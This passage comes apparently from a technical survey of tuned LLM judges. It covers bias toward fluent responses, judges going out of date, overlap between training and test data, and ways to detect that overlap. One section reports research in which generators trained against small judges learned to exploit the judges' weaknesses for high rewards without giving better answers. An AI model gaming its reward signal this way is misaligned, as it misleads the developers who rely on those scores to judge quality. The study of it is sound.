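Judges scored moderately lower on unfamiliar test sets that used the format they had learned. JudgeLM-7B scored 14 points lower on PandaLM's test than on its own. GPT-4's score dropped 8 points between the same two tests, so more than half of JudgeLM-7B's drop may reflect a harder test. Auto-J beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own pairs.

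Changing the format hurt performance much more. When Prometheus had to choose between two responses, it matched fewer labels than random guessing would. Having it score each response separately and comparing the scores raised its result on JudgeLM's test from 24.6% to 54.2%. The four judges also did poorly on MT-Bench's two-turn conversations, scoring between 48.7% and 55.2%, while GPT-4 scored 66.9%.

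New instructions often had little effect. Auto-J's accuracy at detecting false answers was 58.3% with a prompt about factuality and 59.6% with its ordinary prompt. JudgeLM and PandaLM kept giving the verdict first even when told to explain first. Huang and colleagues conclude that the judges had lost their general ability to follow instructions, but their results are mixed. A safety prompt raised Auto-J's accuracy on pairs from a safety benchmark from 71.8% to 86.9%. Adding solved examples to the prompt lowered JudgeLM's score on PandaLM's test from 68.2% to 41.1%, but it also lowered GPT-4's from 75.8% to 64.9%.

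### Responses that only look better

LLMBar has one set of natural pairs and four adversarial sets, in which the incorrect response looks better, for instance because it is longer or more fluent. Random guessing scores 50%.

| LLMBar set | GPT-4, prompted | JudgeLM-7B | PandaLM-7B | Auto-J-13B | Prometheus-7B | DeBERTa classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 93.5 | 62.0 | 59.0 | 70.0 | 53.0 | 62.0 |
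| Neighbor | 64.2 | 23.1 | 16.5 | 20.9 | 22.4 | 26.9 |
| GPTInst | 76.6 | 26.1 | 21.7 | 21.7 | 17.4 | 42.4 |
| GPTOut | 76.6 | 46.8 | 42.6 | 46.8 | 27.7 | 55.3 |
| Manual | 75.0 | 28.3 | 26.1 | 23.9 | 32.6 | 34.8 |

JudgeLM missed the better response in about three of every four Neighbor pairs. Weak judging alone would not produce a score this far below 50%, so JudgeLM was responding systematically to something, most likely the surface qualities that these sets exploit. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model trained to write fluent, wordy text also comes to prefer it. The DeBERTa classifier, a much smaller model that only outputs a class, was somewhat less biased but still scored below 50% on three of the four adversarial sets.

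They did not test the base models before tuning, so the table can't show whether tuning caused the bias. Small size alone doesn't explain it. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), untuned open models with up to 9 billion parameters averaged 56.8% on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, which is not much better than guessing, while the four tuned judges average roughly 25% to 31%. The untuned models are also newer, which could explain part of the gap. A prompting method that supplies a reference answer raised them to 72.7%, about the level of GPT-4 in the table.

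### Is a tuned judge only a classifier?

Huang and colleagues concluded more broadly that tuning turns a language model into a "task-specific classifier". To support this, they trained three new models on each judge's data. The first was Vicuna-7B, which wrote its judgment as text. The second was Vicuna-7B with a new output layer that gives only a class or a score. The third was DeBERTa, which is about a twentieth of the size.

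The three models scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, and 72.4%, 70.9% and 72.3% on PandaLM's. DeBERTa fell well behind only on Auto-J's test, probably because it accepts at most 512 tokens and many of those records are longer. On JudgeLM's test, the three models' verdicts also agreed more with one another (F1 of 83 to 85) than with GPT-4's (64 to 65).

This is good evidence that a high score on a judge's own test requires little more than fitting the labels. It is weaker evidence about how the larger models reach their verdicts, because three models trained on the same labels would give similar verdicts even if all three had learned to judge well. A better test would change a superficial cue without changing the correct answer, and compare the same model before and after tuning.

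In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) ran such a test on a related task, in which the judge reads the log of an AI agent's run and names the step that caused a failure. In one dataset, the method used to insert errors also made the agent's written reasoning stop right after the faulty step in 310 of 311 runs. GPT-4.1 found the faulty step 58.8% of the time, while tuned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-8B found it at least 99.7% of the time.

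Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning after the faulty step. The tuned 1.5-billion-parameter judges lost 98 to 99 points, and the tuned 8-billion-parameter judges lost 31 to 36. Qwen3-8B lost only 4.5 points before tuning, and GPT-4.1 lost 4.2. Tuning clearly caused the dependence on the cue in this case. Preference data rarely contains such a perfect cue, so losses in pairwise judging should be smaller, but this dependence could not be detected from the near-perfect scores.

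Later pairwise judges fit the classifier description to different degrees. These scores come from *JudgePanel*:

| Judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untuned | 78.8 | 57.7 | 65.7 | 38.1 |
| JudgeLRM-7B | 76.3 | 55.8 | 66.5 | 37.8 |
| CompassJudger2-7B | 89.2 | 63.4 | 75.3 | 40.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, untuned | 84.5 | 63.1 | 73.6 | 41.7 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator, 70B | 90.5 | 63.1 | 74.6 | 41.7 |
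| Skywork-Critic-70B | 90.5 | 65.8 | 74.5 | 40.5 |

JudgeLRM, which was trained on JudgeLM's records, does no better here than an ordinary chat model of the same size and family. The two tuned 70-billion-parameter judges lead Llama-3.3 by 6 points on RewardBench but by 3 points or less on the other benchmarks. However, CompassJudger2 beats the untuned 7-billion-parameter model on all four benchmarks, so a tuned judge can do well across several.

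The training method may matter too. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests two judges of images and text on a pairwise format absent from their training. The judge trained with reinforcement learning did well, while the one trained with SFT did badly. But changing the method doesn't remove every limit, and untuned models are also uneven. Laddha and colleagues found that the gap between mathematics and general questions ranged from under 10% to nearly 40% across families of untuned models. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) includes Prometheus 2 because it accepts custom criteria, but concludes that most specialised judges are too limited for general use.

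*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests why tuning on one dataset can fail on another. The study had 21 untuned judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public sources, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and level of detail. Two judges had severe position bias. Among the other 19, judges that picked different overall winners still agreed 85.9% of the time on which response had more of a given attribute. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how much each attribute should count, although they agreed only 64.2% of the time on factual accuracy.

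Datasets differ in the same way. Preferred responses tend to be wordier in Nectar and less wordy in PPE Best-of-K. A judge that correctly learns from Nectar to prefer wordier responses will apply the wrong preference to PPE Best-of-K, even if it interprets every response correctly.

### Judging newer generators

The responses can change even when the questions and the prompt stay the same. Singh and colleagues trained judges on responses from older, weaker generators and tested them on responses from newer, stronger ones, and also did the reverse. Their main dataset, DeepScaleR, has 40,000 competition-style mathematics problems with known answers. Each generator answered every problem 20 times. The weak generators, such as Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2-7B, were right 17% to 26% of the time, and the strong ones, such as Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B, were right 42% to 50% of the time.

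As in JudgeBench, each pair has one correct and one incorrect response from the same generator. The weak and strong sets use the same questions. Singh and colleagues used judgments written by GPT-4o to tune Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B with SFT, with DPO and with both losses combined. No judge trained on its own base model's responses.

Let A_strong(J_weak) be the consistent accuracy on strong responses of a judge trained on weak ones, and likewise for the other combinations. The three main measures are

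future-proofing = A_strong(J_weak) − A_weak(J_weak)

benefit from retraining = A_strong(J_strong) − A_strong(J_weak)

backward compatibility = A_weak(J_strong) − A_weak(J_weak).

For example, Ministral-8B with both losses scored 56.7% on weak responses and 53.3% on strong ones after training on weak responses. After training on strong responses instead, it scored 58.8% and 60.9%. Its future-proofing is therefore −3.5 points (from unrounded scores), its benefit from retraining is 7.6 and its backward compatibility is 2.1. These are the values for all nine judges, on questions absent from training (the judges generally do better on questions they have trained on):

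| Base model | Training | Future-proofing | Benefit from retraining | Backward compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | −4.2 | 0.3 | −1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | −5.5 | 7.0 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both | −3.2 | 4.0 | −0.9 |
| Ministral-8B | SFT | −4.0 | 2.0 | −3.3 |
| Ministral-8B | DPO | −1.6 | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| Ministral-8B | Both | −3.5 | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| Mistral-24B | SFT | −0.9 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
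| Mistral-24B | DPO | −3.2 | 4.4 | −2.3 |
| Mistral-24B | Both | −6.2 | 5.9 | −2.9 |

The paper's text attributes the largest gain, 7.6 points, to Mistral-24B with DPO, but its raw scores give 4.4 for that judge.

The tuned judges' future-proofing values are probably negative because strong generators' mistakes are harder to spot. Singh and colleagues instead read the negative values as a failure to generalise to stronger responses. But the untuned base models, which never trained on weak responses, also score 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on strong responses than on weak ones. Their average drop is 3.5 points, almost the same as the tuned judges' 3.6.

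The gain from retraining is better evidence that a judge goes out of date, because it comes from comparing two judges on the same pairs. The gain is always positive and averages 4.1 points, although the SFT gains are small enough to be noise. Generally better training data can't explain it, since judges trained on strong responses do worse on weak ones, by 1.1 points on average. Retraining also improved every judge by 1.3 to 4.4 points on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects.

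An outdated judge is still far better than an untuned one. On strong responses, Llama-3.1-8B scored 27.8% before tuning, 55.3% after training on weak responses with both losses, and 59.3% after training on strong ones. But the strong generators in this study are now old, and the drop in score from training on weak responses may grow as the gap between generators widens.

Continual training, which updates an existing judge, was less effective than retraining from scratch. Singh and colleagues took the DPO judges trained on weak responses and trained them for one more pass on strong ones. Scores on strong responses rose by 3.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.7 for Mistral-24B, and didn't change for Ministral-8B. All three stayed about 4 points below judges trained from scratch on strong responses. The raw scores don't support the paper's claim that this gap nearly disappears for two of the models.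 The judges trained from scratch had three passes through the strong data, so a longer update might do better. For a developer who has kept the original recipe, these scores favor retraining from scratch.

### Small tuned judges against frontier models

Tuning has the clearest advantage when the criterion is narrow and the user has labelled examples of it. A Qwen3-8B judge tuned by Zangooei and colleagues beat Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT 5.6 on average over six yes-or-no criteria, but the gap varied widely. On "AI-ness", which apparently means whether an answer reads as machine-written, the tuned model had an F1 of 74.2, the untuned Qwen3-8B 64.0 and GPT 5.6 only 35.9, presumably because GPT 5.6 was applying a different definition from the dataset's. Whether a tool call has the right parameters leaves less room for interpretation, and on that criterion the tuned model scored 89.9, behind Gemini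 at 92.0 and GPT 5.6 at 91.2.

A model tuned on local labels also learns how often to use each answer. *When Rubrics Change* (2026) tests models that grade essays. The untuned Llama-3.1-8B gave most essays one of a few common grades, so it had reasonable accuracy but missed the rarer grades. Tuning corrected this, and the best tuned model performed about as well as GPT-5-mini.

Document classification shows a similar effect. In *A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (2026), tuning on an operator's own documents raised Qwen3.5 9B's score from 80.6% to 91.1%. Claude Opus 5 scored 92.3% with only a prompt, and five other commercial models scored between 85.0% and 92.1%. These three tasks are close to what many organisations want a small judge to do, although none of them is pairwise judging.

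Broad pairwise judging needs many more labels. Cao and colleagues tuned four models on three-quarters of their pairs, about 37,500, and tested them on the rest. Tuning raised Qwen3.5-4B from 63.8% to 72.9%. The 21 untuned judges averaged 66.5%; they include Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and have up to 2.8 trillion parameters. But the best untuned judges scored above that average, and the small model had trained on all 17 sources in the test, so this doesn't show that it would beat them on a new source.

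With only 256 labels per source, tuning changed the four models' scores by between −2.1 and +1.9 points. Fitting weights to the attribute comparisons worked better. If d lists a judge's comparisons of A and B on the 87 attributes, then

P(A is better) = σ(b + w·d),

where the labels determine the weights w and the constant b, and the language model itself doesn't change. This gained 1.7 to 4.1 points from the same 256 labels per source. It is expensive to run in full, because each attribute requires a separate judgment in both orders, or 174 judgments per pair.

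A few hundred labels can also improve a judge that is already well trained. The 14-billion-parameter *JudgePanel* model gained 1.1 to 3.5 points per benchmark from extra training on 200 to 500 examples from related datasets.

Users can use different judges for different pairs. Huang and colleagues measured the average entropy of the tuned judge's output, subtracted that of its base model, and used the result to send GPT-4 the half of the pairs on which the tuned judge was less certain. This raised the average score over four tests from 69.7% with JudgeLM-7B alone to 77.5%, close to GPT-4's 78.9%, at half the cost of using GPT-4 for every pair. The models are old, but the method still suits a small judge that handles familiar cases well and is uncertain about the others.

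### When a generator trains against the judge

A tuned judge can also compete with a larger prompted model as a source of training rewards. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter generator with rewards from either a tuned Llama-3.1-8B judge or a prompted GPT-OSS-120B. The larger judge generally gave better results, but the gap was small. GPT-OSS-120B also did much of the final scoring, which may have favoured the generator it had trained.

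Shared judging of this kind can hide a more serious problem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B as a "gold-standard" judge to label the data for tuning smaller Qwen3 judges, which then rewarded generators during reinforcement learning. Some of the small judges gave a score directly, while others learned from the large judge's reasoning and reasoned before scoring. Liu and colleagues measured agreement with the large judge using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does, here on a scale up to 100.

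A 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason reached 87.8, and a 4-billion-parameter judge that did reached 85.9. Generators trained with the non-reasoning judge as the reward earned higher and higher rewards from it, but the large judge's scores for them eventually fell. Larger non-reasoning judges delayed this decline but did not prevent it. Generators trained with the reasoning judge scored highly with both that judge and the large one.

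Liu and colleagues read 100 responses from one of these generators and found that it had achieved its high scores by learning to exploit weaknesses in the judges, not by giving better answers. The same generator, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, also scored 89.6% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, where Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%. A generator trained with a tuned pairwise reasoning judge exploited judges in a similar way, even though that judge agreed with the large judge on 94.8% of pairs.

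Small differences in agreement predicted these outcomes poorly. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge trained with reinforcement learning alone reached agreement of 85.1, less than a point below the judge that had also learned from the large judge's reasoning. But the large judge's scores for its generators still declined, as they had with the judges that didn't reason.

An agreement score measures how well a judge performs on responses from existing generators. Training a generator on the judge's scores changes its responses and favours those the judge overrates. Suppose the judge wrongly gives one response in a thousand the top score. The agreement test in this study had 738 examples, so it would probably contain at most one such response. A generator that learns to produce them gets the top reward every time, so it may end up producing little else.

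A developer who plans to train against a judge should therefore test the judge on responses from a generator that has already trained against it. Scoring those responses with a second judge helps, and it exposed the failures of the judges that didn't reason. But neither GPT-OSS-120B nor GPT-4.1 detected the problem with the reasoning judges, and people found it only by reading the responses.

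## Overlap between a judge's training data and its test sets

A test score should show how well a judge compares responses that are new to it. If the judge was trained on the test material, or on something close to it, part of the score may come from memory. Researchers call this overlap contamination. It happens easily because public preference datasets contain questions taken from one another, and judge benchmarks use the same sources.

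### Kinds of overlap

Suppose a test pair consists of a competition problem whose answer is 204, a response that reaches 204 and a response that reaches 210. A judge could have met this material before in four ways, which run roughly from the most serious to the least:

- It trained on the same pair with the same label. It can repeat the verdict without reading either response.
- It trained on the same problem with other responses. It has had the chance to learn that the answer is 204, so it can pick the response that ends in 204 without checking the working. If the question is open-ended, it may instead remember what the annotators cared about, such as a word limit.
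- It trained on a paraphrase of the problem. This gives the same advantage if the judge recognises the problem, and it is harder to detect.
- Its base model read the problem and a solution during pre-training, before anyone trained it as a judge. It has no preference label to remember, but the solution is often enough.

A judge that knows the boiling point of ethanol should use it, because the fact will help with other questions too. Remembering the number 204 won't help with the next problem, and readers can't tell from the test score which kind of memory the judge relied on.

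A place lower on the list doesn't guarantee a smaller effect. Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B on ordinary instructions mixed with benchmark items, each repeated three times. They compared it with a model trained on the same number of examples but no benchmark items. These models answer multiple-choice questions and are not judges.

| Training items compared with test items | TruthfulQA, clean | TruthfulQA, contaminated | MMLU, clean | MMLU, contaminated |
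|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 28.7% | 97.6% | 45.1% | 89.2% |
| Paraphrases | 24.9% | 97.1% | 43.4% | 87.5% |
| Other items from the same benchmark | 26.9% | 86.1% | 40.6% | 47.5% |

Training on paraphrases raised the scores about as much as training on exact copies. Training on other items from the same benchmark added only 7 points on MMLU but 59 on TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA asks about popular misconceptions, so a model can probably learn from some of its items that the familiar-sounding answer is usually wrong. Chai and colleagues count this kind of training as contamination too, although every ordinary train-test split allows it. Such gains are a good reason not to rely on a judge's score on the held-out part of its own dataset, even if no question appears twice.

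### How much overlap raises a score

Let f be the share of test items that also appeared in training. The judge's score on the whole test is

score = f × (accuracy on leaked items) + (1 − f) × (accuracy on clean items).

A hypothetical judge with f = 0.59 that is right on 95% of leaked items and 75% of clean ones would score 0.59 × 95 + 0.41 × 75 = 86.8%. If leaked and clean items are equally difficult, the inflation is f times the gap between the two accuracies, or 0.59 × 20 = 11.8 points. A rival judge that has seen none of the items and is right on 80% of them would score almost 7 points lower, although it is 5 points better on new pairs.

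The inflation depends on the gap as much as on f. If 90% of a test has leaked but the judge remembers so little that the gap is 1 point, the score rises by 0.9 points. If 5% has leaked but the gap is 25 points, the score rises by about 1.3 points. Many audits only count the overlapping items, which measures f but not the gap.

Part of the gap may exist because the leaked items are easier, and the untrained base model provides a control for this. Suppose the base model scores 65% on the leaked items and 60% on the clean ones. Then 5 points of the judge's 20-point gap reflect easier items, and the inflation is about 9 points instead of 12.

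### Identical pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference

The share of 0.59 in the example comes from a real dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference, which has separate training and validation splits. Hong and colleagues cleaned both splits for *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*. They first removed the multilingual pairs and the ties. About 35% of the remaining rows were exact duplicates. After they removed duplicates within each split, about 918 of the roughly 1,553 validation rows were identical to a training row. They removed those too, which left about 635 validation rows.

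The accuracies of 95% and 75% in the example are invented. Hong and colleagues removed the duplicates without measuring their effect on a score, and they report their main results on two other benchmarks. They identified duplicates by comparing only the conversation and the two responses, so a few of the copies could have a different label. Duplicates within the training split also do some harm, because a pair that appears twice counts double in training.

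Wang and colleagues also test on this validation split. They reward judges for explanations that match human ones, train for one epoch on the HelpSteer3 training set, and compare this reward with an ordinary verdict reward. If they used the splits as Nvidia released them, both judges had already trained on a large part of the test pairs, which would inflate their accuracies. This need not change which judge scores higher, because both trained on the same pairs, but one kind of training may encourage more memorising than the other. A single pass of reinforcement learning probably causes less memorising than several passes of SFT, so the inflation could be well below 12 points.

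### New responses to questions seen in training

Singh and colleagues trained judges to choose between a right and a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, and measured how having seen a question in training affects a judge's accuracy. They sampled new responses to some training questions and some held-out questions, and built a test of 2,500 response pairs from each group. The table shows consistent accuracy, which requires the right verdict in both presentation orders, for judges trained and tested on responses from the stronger generators. "Both" combines the SFT and DPO losses.

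| Base model | Training | Seen questions | Unseen questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 28.41 | 27.76 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 46.41 | 42.21 | 4.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | 43.74 | 40.91 | 2.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both | 65.15 | 59.27 | 5.88 |
| Ministral-8B | None | 28.72 | 29.14 | −0.42 |
| Ministral-8B | SFT | 43.31 | 43.90 | −0.59 |
| Ministral-8B | DPO | 64.69 | 59.15 | 5.54 |
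| Ministral-8B | Both | 67.30 | 60.86 | 6.44 |
| Mistral-24B | None | 37.69 | 38.03 | −0.34 |
| Mistral-24B | SFT | 50.07 | 47.70 | 2.37 |
| Mistral-24B | DPO | 79.12 | 69.73 | 9.39 |
| Mistral-24B | Both | 81.31 | 71.14 | 10.17 |

The untrained models did about equally well on both groups of questions, so the groups are similar in difficulty and the gaps must come from training. Each gap has a margin of error of two to three points. Some of the SFT gaps could be due to chance, but most of the others are too large for that. The largest model has the largest gaps, which fits the idea that memorization causes them.

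The judges seem to have learned something about the training questions, not just the style of particular generators. In eight of nine cases, judges trained only on weaker generators' responses were better at judging stronger generators' responses to training questions than to unseen ones. Mistral-24B with DPO, for example, scored 72.16 on seen questions and 65.36 on unseen ones. The simplest explanation is that the judges had learned some of the answers.

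The gaps are smaller on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro. For judges trained and tested on the stronger responses, they range from 1.4 to 4.5 points. But the untrained models also did 0.9 to 1.4 points better on the seen questions, so these were slightly easier. Subtracting that difference leaves gaps of 0 to 3.6 points.

A developer who splits a dataset at random can accidentally put pairs for the same question in both the training and test sets. Suppose each question has five pairs and a random 10% of all pairs go into the test set. A test pair's question is absent from training only if its other four pairs also land in the test set, which has a probability of 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. Even with two pairs per question, 90% of the test pairs share a question with a training pair.

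Singh and colleagues conclude from their result that training a judge on the questions it will later evaluate can improve it considerably. Such training is sensible for a team that compares every new version of its product on the same 500 prompts, but the resulting accuracy applies only to those prompts.

### The Skywork audit

Overlap between training and test questions does not always raise a judge's score. The best-known audit concerns the 80,000 selected pairs used to train the Skywork scalar reward models. The RewardBench team warned Liu and colleagues that about 5,000 prompts in one of their sources, Magpie Ultra, might overlap with the benchmark. Liu and colleagues ran the team's script, which looks for shared sequences of 7 to 13 words, on their own data and on two other popular datasets. They then made a second version of their data by removing the matching pairs that came from Magpie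 Ultra.

| Dataset | Training prompts that match RewardBench | RewardBench prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |
| Skywork, first version | 5,402 | 673 |
| Skywork, second version | 445 | 460 |

The removal cut the number of matching training prompts by 92%, the figure people usually quote, but the number of affected RewardBench prompts fell by only 32%. The inflation formula depends on the share of the test that has leaked, and the remaining 460 prompts are still a substantial part of a benchmark with 2,985 pairs.

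The overlap probably came from a language model. To make Magpie data, researchers give a chat model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model writes a plausible question. Llama 3.1 405B wrote the questions in Magpie Ultra, and the RewardBench team suspects that the model had been trained on the benchmark's prompts and reproduced them. Some of those prompts are also older than the benchmark, because RewardBench draws partly on sets such as LLMBar, which include prompts from widely used training data such as Alpaca. Dataset makers can therefore include test questions without ever looking at the test.

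After retraining on the second version of the training data, the RewardBench score rose from 92.5 to 93.1 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the 27-billion-parameter model. If the first version had inflated the scores, they should have fallen. The increase has several possible explanations.

Liu and colleagues suspect that the labels are the cause. The overlapping pairs share prompts with RewardBench, but Llama wrote new responses to the prompts in Magpie Ultra, and another reward model, ArmoRM, decided which were better. If ArmoRM's preferences differ from those that RewardBench tests, training on these pairs teaches a model to prefer the wrong responses to prompts that appear in the test. This is plausible, but Liu and colleagues leave a close look at the chosen and rejected responses to later work.

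The training procedure may also have changed. Liu and colleagues used a small validation set to decide when to stop the second round of training, but they describe the first round only as two passes through the data. A better stopping point could easily add half a point.

The half-point rise could be due to chance. It corresponds to about 15 of the benchmark's pairs, and the comparison appears to use one training run per model and version. Category scores also moved in different directions. Chat-Hard, for example, rose by 1.1 points for the smaller model and fell by 1.5 for the larger one.

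Results from a later benchmark suggest that the apparent improvement came from chance or from where training stopped. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested both versions of the larger model on mostly new prompts, and the first scored 75.8 and the second 75.3. Safety may be an exception. It improved for both models on RewardBench, and for the larger one it also rose from 94.2 to 96.9 on RewardBench 2. Removing thousands of synthetic pairs gave the safety pairs a larger share of the training data, which may have helped.

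This evidence suggests that the matching prompts had little effect on the scores. It does not support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that removing contamination improves performance. When they also removed all the remaining pairs with matching prompts, the results were almost the same. Preference 700K has more matches than either Skywork version, and the models trained on it scored lower.

This is compatible with the gaps that Singh and colleagues found. Remembering the answer to a mathematics problem helps because the answer is the same in training and in testing. Many chat prompts have no single answer, and remembering that one response beat another is of little use when the test contains a different pair of responses.

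### Finding the overlap

When the training data is available, a developer can search it in three passes, from the cheapest method to the most expensive.

The first step is hashing, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint that is always the same for identical texts. Hong and colleagues applied the hash function SHA-1 to the conversation and both responses together, kept the first row with each fingerprint, and dropped validation rows whose fingerprint also occurred in training. This needs only one pass through the data. However, changing a single character changes the whole fingerprint, so the method misses copies with an extra space or with the two responses swapped. Standardising the spacing and sorting the responses before hashing catches these copies. Hashing only the question also finds repeated questions with different responses.

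The second pass flags any training prompt that shares a sequence of seven consecutive words, called a 7-gram, with a test prompt. This catches copies with small edits or added text, but not translations or thorough paraphrases. It also misses prompts shorter than seven words, such as "Name a color of the rainbow" in RewardBench 2. False alarms are common, because hundreds of unrelated programming tasks could begin with "Write a Python function that takes a list". Requiring 13 consecutive words instead of seven gives fewer false alarms but more misses.

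The third pass compares meanings. An embedding model converts each question into a vector, a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure for two vectors u and v is their cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when they point the same way. For each test question, the program finds the most similar training questions, and a person or a language model decides whether any of them is really the same. That decision matters because similar vectors can belong to different questions. The cheapest and the fastest way from Paris to Rome have different answers, but the two questions would score as very similar. For a test of 3,000 questions, checking the ten nearest neighbours of each takes 30,000 decisions. The method misses paraphrases that the embedding model places far apart, and the checker will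 make some mistakes.

Removing the leaked items that a search finds doesn't remove all of the inflation. If a search finds 80% of the leaked items in the earlier example and the developer drops them from the test, leaked items still make up 22% of what remains, and the score is 79.5% instead of the true 75%. Chai and colleagues prove that a detector that misses any leaked items leaves some inflation. They also note that scores on a filtered test are no longer directly comparable with published results on the full test.

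### Test items in the base model

These searches are impossible for most base models because their developers don't publish the pre-training data. Researchers instead have to look for signs of memorisation in the model's behaviour, such as an unusually low loss on the test items or the ability to complete a test question from its first half. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) argues that neither sign is conclusive, because a model can have a low loss on items it hasn't memorised, and the first half of a question may reveal enough for it to guess the rest.

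Its own test gives the model some solved examples and one test question, without the hint, and lets it keep writing after it answers. Some models then write out other questions from the same test. An item counts as leaked only if the full question, any options or context, and the reference answer all match the original, ignoring capitalization and spacing. Items already in the prompt don't count.

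The study tried this on four public base models and 20 benchmarks. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of the programming benchmark HumanEval, including a misspelling in one of the original problems. It also reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA, 80.1% of the school mathematics set GSM8K and 34.6% of GPQA-Main, a set of science questions. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 73.8% of HumanEval but only 4.4% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval, and Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base reproduced 6.7%. Neither reproduced anything from OpenBookQA or GPQA-Main.

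This is very strong evidence that test items were in the training data. The effect on the scores is harder to establish. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* recalculates each score with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average falls from 85.2 to 68.6, which moves it from first to last among the four models. But this assumes the model could not have solved any leaked item without having seen it. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score falls from 91.2% to 17.2%. Since 19.9% of the items had not leaked, ERNIE must have answered about 86% of those correctly, compared with about 92% of the leaked ones. By the inflation formula, leakage added about 5 points to the GSM8K score, rather than the 74 that the recalculation removes. The true figure may be higher, because the model could also remember items that it didn't write out.

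Another approach is to change the test slightly and see whether the score holds. In the same study, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of 89 familiar coding tasks but 62.5% after changes to their requirements or starting code. The changed tasks could be harder, so memory may not explain the whole drop.

Leakage in base models matters for judges because several judge benchmarks reuse these questions. According to Malik and colleagues, the Correctness part of the PPE benchmark draws on GPQA, IFEval, MATH, MBPP and MMLU. A judge built on a model that knows the GPQA answers can pick the right response by recalling them, and a search of the judge's own training data wouldn't detect this. The trained judges covered so far start from other base models, mostly Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral, so the leak rates above don't apply to them. A developer can partly control for leakage by testing the base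 model as a judge before and after training. Leakage should raise both scores, so the difference between them is a fairer measure of what the training added. This doesn't help compare judges built on different base models.

### Cleaner tests

The easiest remedy is to split the data by question. The developer groups all pairs that share a question, adds close paraphrases to the same group, and assigns each group entirely to training or to testing. This removes the first three kinds of overlap within a dataset, but not overlap with outside benchmarks or overlap that comes from the base model.

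A test can't have leaked into a base model if its questions first appeared after the model's training ended. A recent release date doesn't guarantee this, because a new benchmark can reuse old questions. Malik and colleagues point out that RM-Bench, ReWordBench and M-RewardBench all use RewardBench's pool of prompts, with changes to style, wording or language. A judge trained on RewardBench prompts has therefore already trained on versions of many questions in these newer tests. Even a test with new questions can leak into later models, which may train on it once it is public.

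For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues tried to start again with new questions. They took previously unreleased messages from real users to chatbots, collected with consent through the WildChat project. They used classifiers and manual checks to sort the messages by subject and quality, and narrowed about 3,000 candidates to 1,865 prompts. About 70% of these are unseen human messages. Another 450 are safety prompts based on an existing dataset, CoCoNot, and the other 102 were written by hand for a category of questions with several correct answers. They also compared the prompts with twenty widely used benchmarks and made sure there was no overlap.

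In most categories of RewardBench 2, the judge must pick one correct response out of four. Leading models score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, but part of that drop comes from having four options, so it doesn't measure contamination. Malik and colleagues also compared individual models' scores on the two benchmarks. The scores agreed closely for reward models they had trained themselves but less well for other developers' models, which may mean that some of those models had adapted to the original benchmark.

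RewardBench 2 uses new prompts, but its overlap check covers only twenty benchmarks for generators, so a developer still has to compare the prompts with the judge's own training data. A test can also share a method with the training data without sharing any text. In the Focus category, the wrong responses answer a slightly altered version of the question. *Self-Taught Evaluators* and J1 made most of their training pairs the same way, so judges trained on such pairs may do better on Focus than on other kinds of error. Training data can have a large effect on Focus scores. With the same base model, the Skywork pairs gave a score of 93.7 and another preference mixture gave 71.3, though the other mixture was 11 points better on factual errors.

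A private test set offers the strongest protection against overlap if it stays private. Sending the questions to a company's model exposes them to that company, and choosing among many versions of a judge by their private scores gradually fits the judge to the test. Outsiders also can't check the labels. Private sets tend to be small because someone has to pay for them, and with 300 pairs, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of 4.5 points. For an organisation that wants a judge for its own material, a few hundred private pairs are probably still more useful than another public benchmark.

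Chai and colleagues keep the test as it is and adjust the model instead. They add small changes to the numerical representation of each question, and train these changes to make the model's output resemble that of a less contaminated version, such as the model before fine-tuning. This could help diagnose a suspicious score, but the new score would be for the altered model, while a judge's users will run the original.

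### What to report with a judge's score

Readers can judge the risk of contamination for themselves if a report does the following:

- Name the base model, its release date and every source of training data, including the model that wrote any synthetic questions.
- Say whether the split was by pair or by question, and whether removing duplicates came first.
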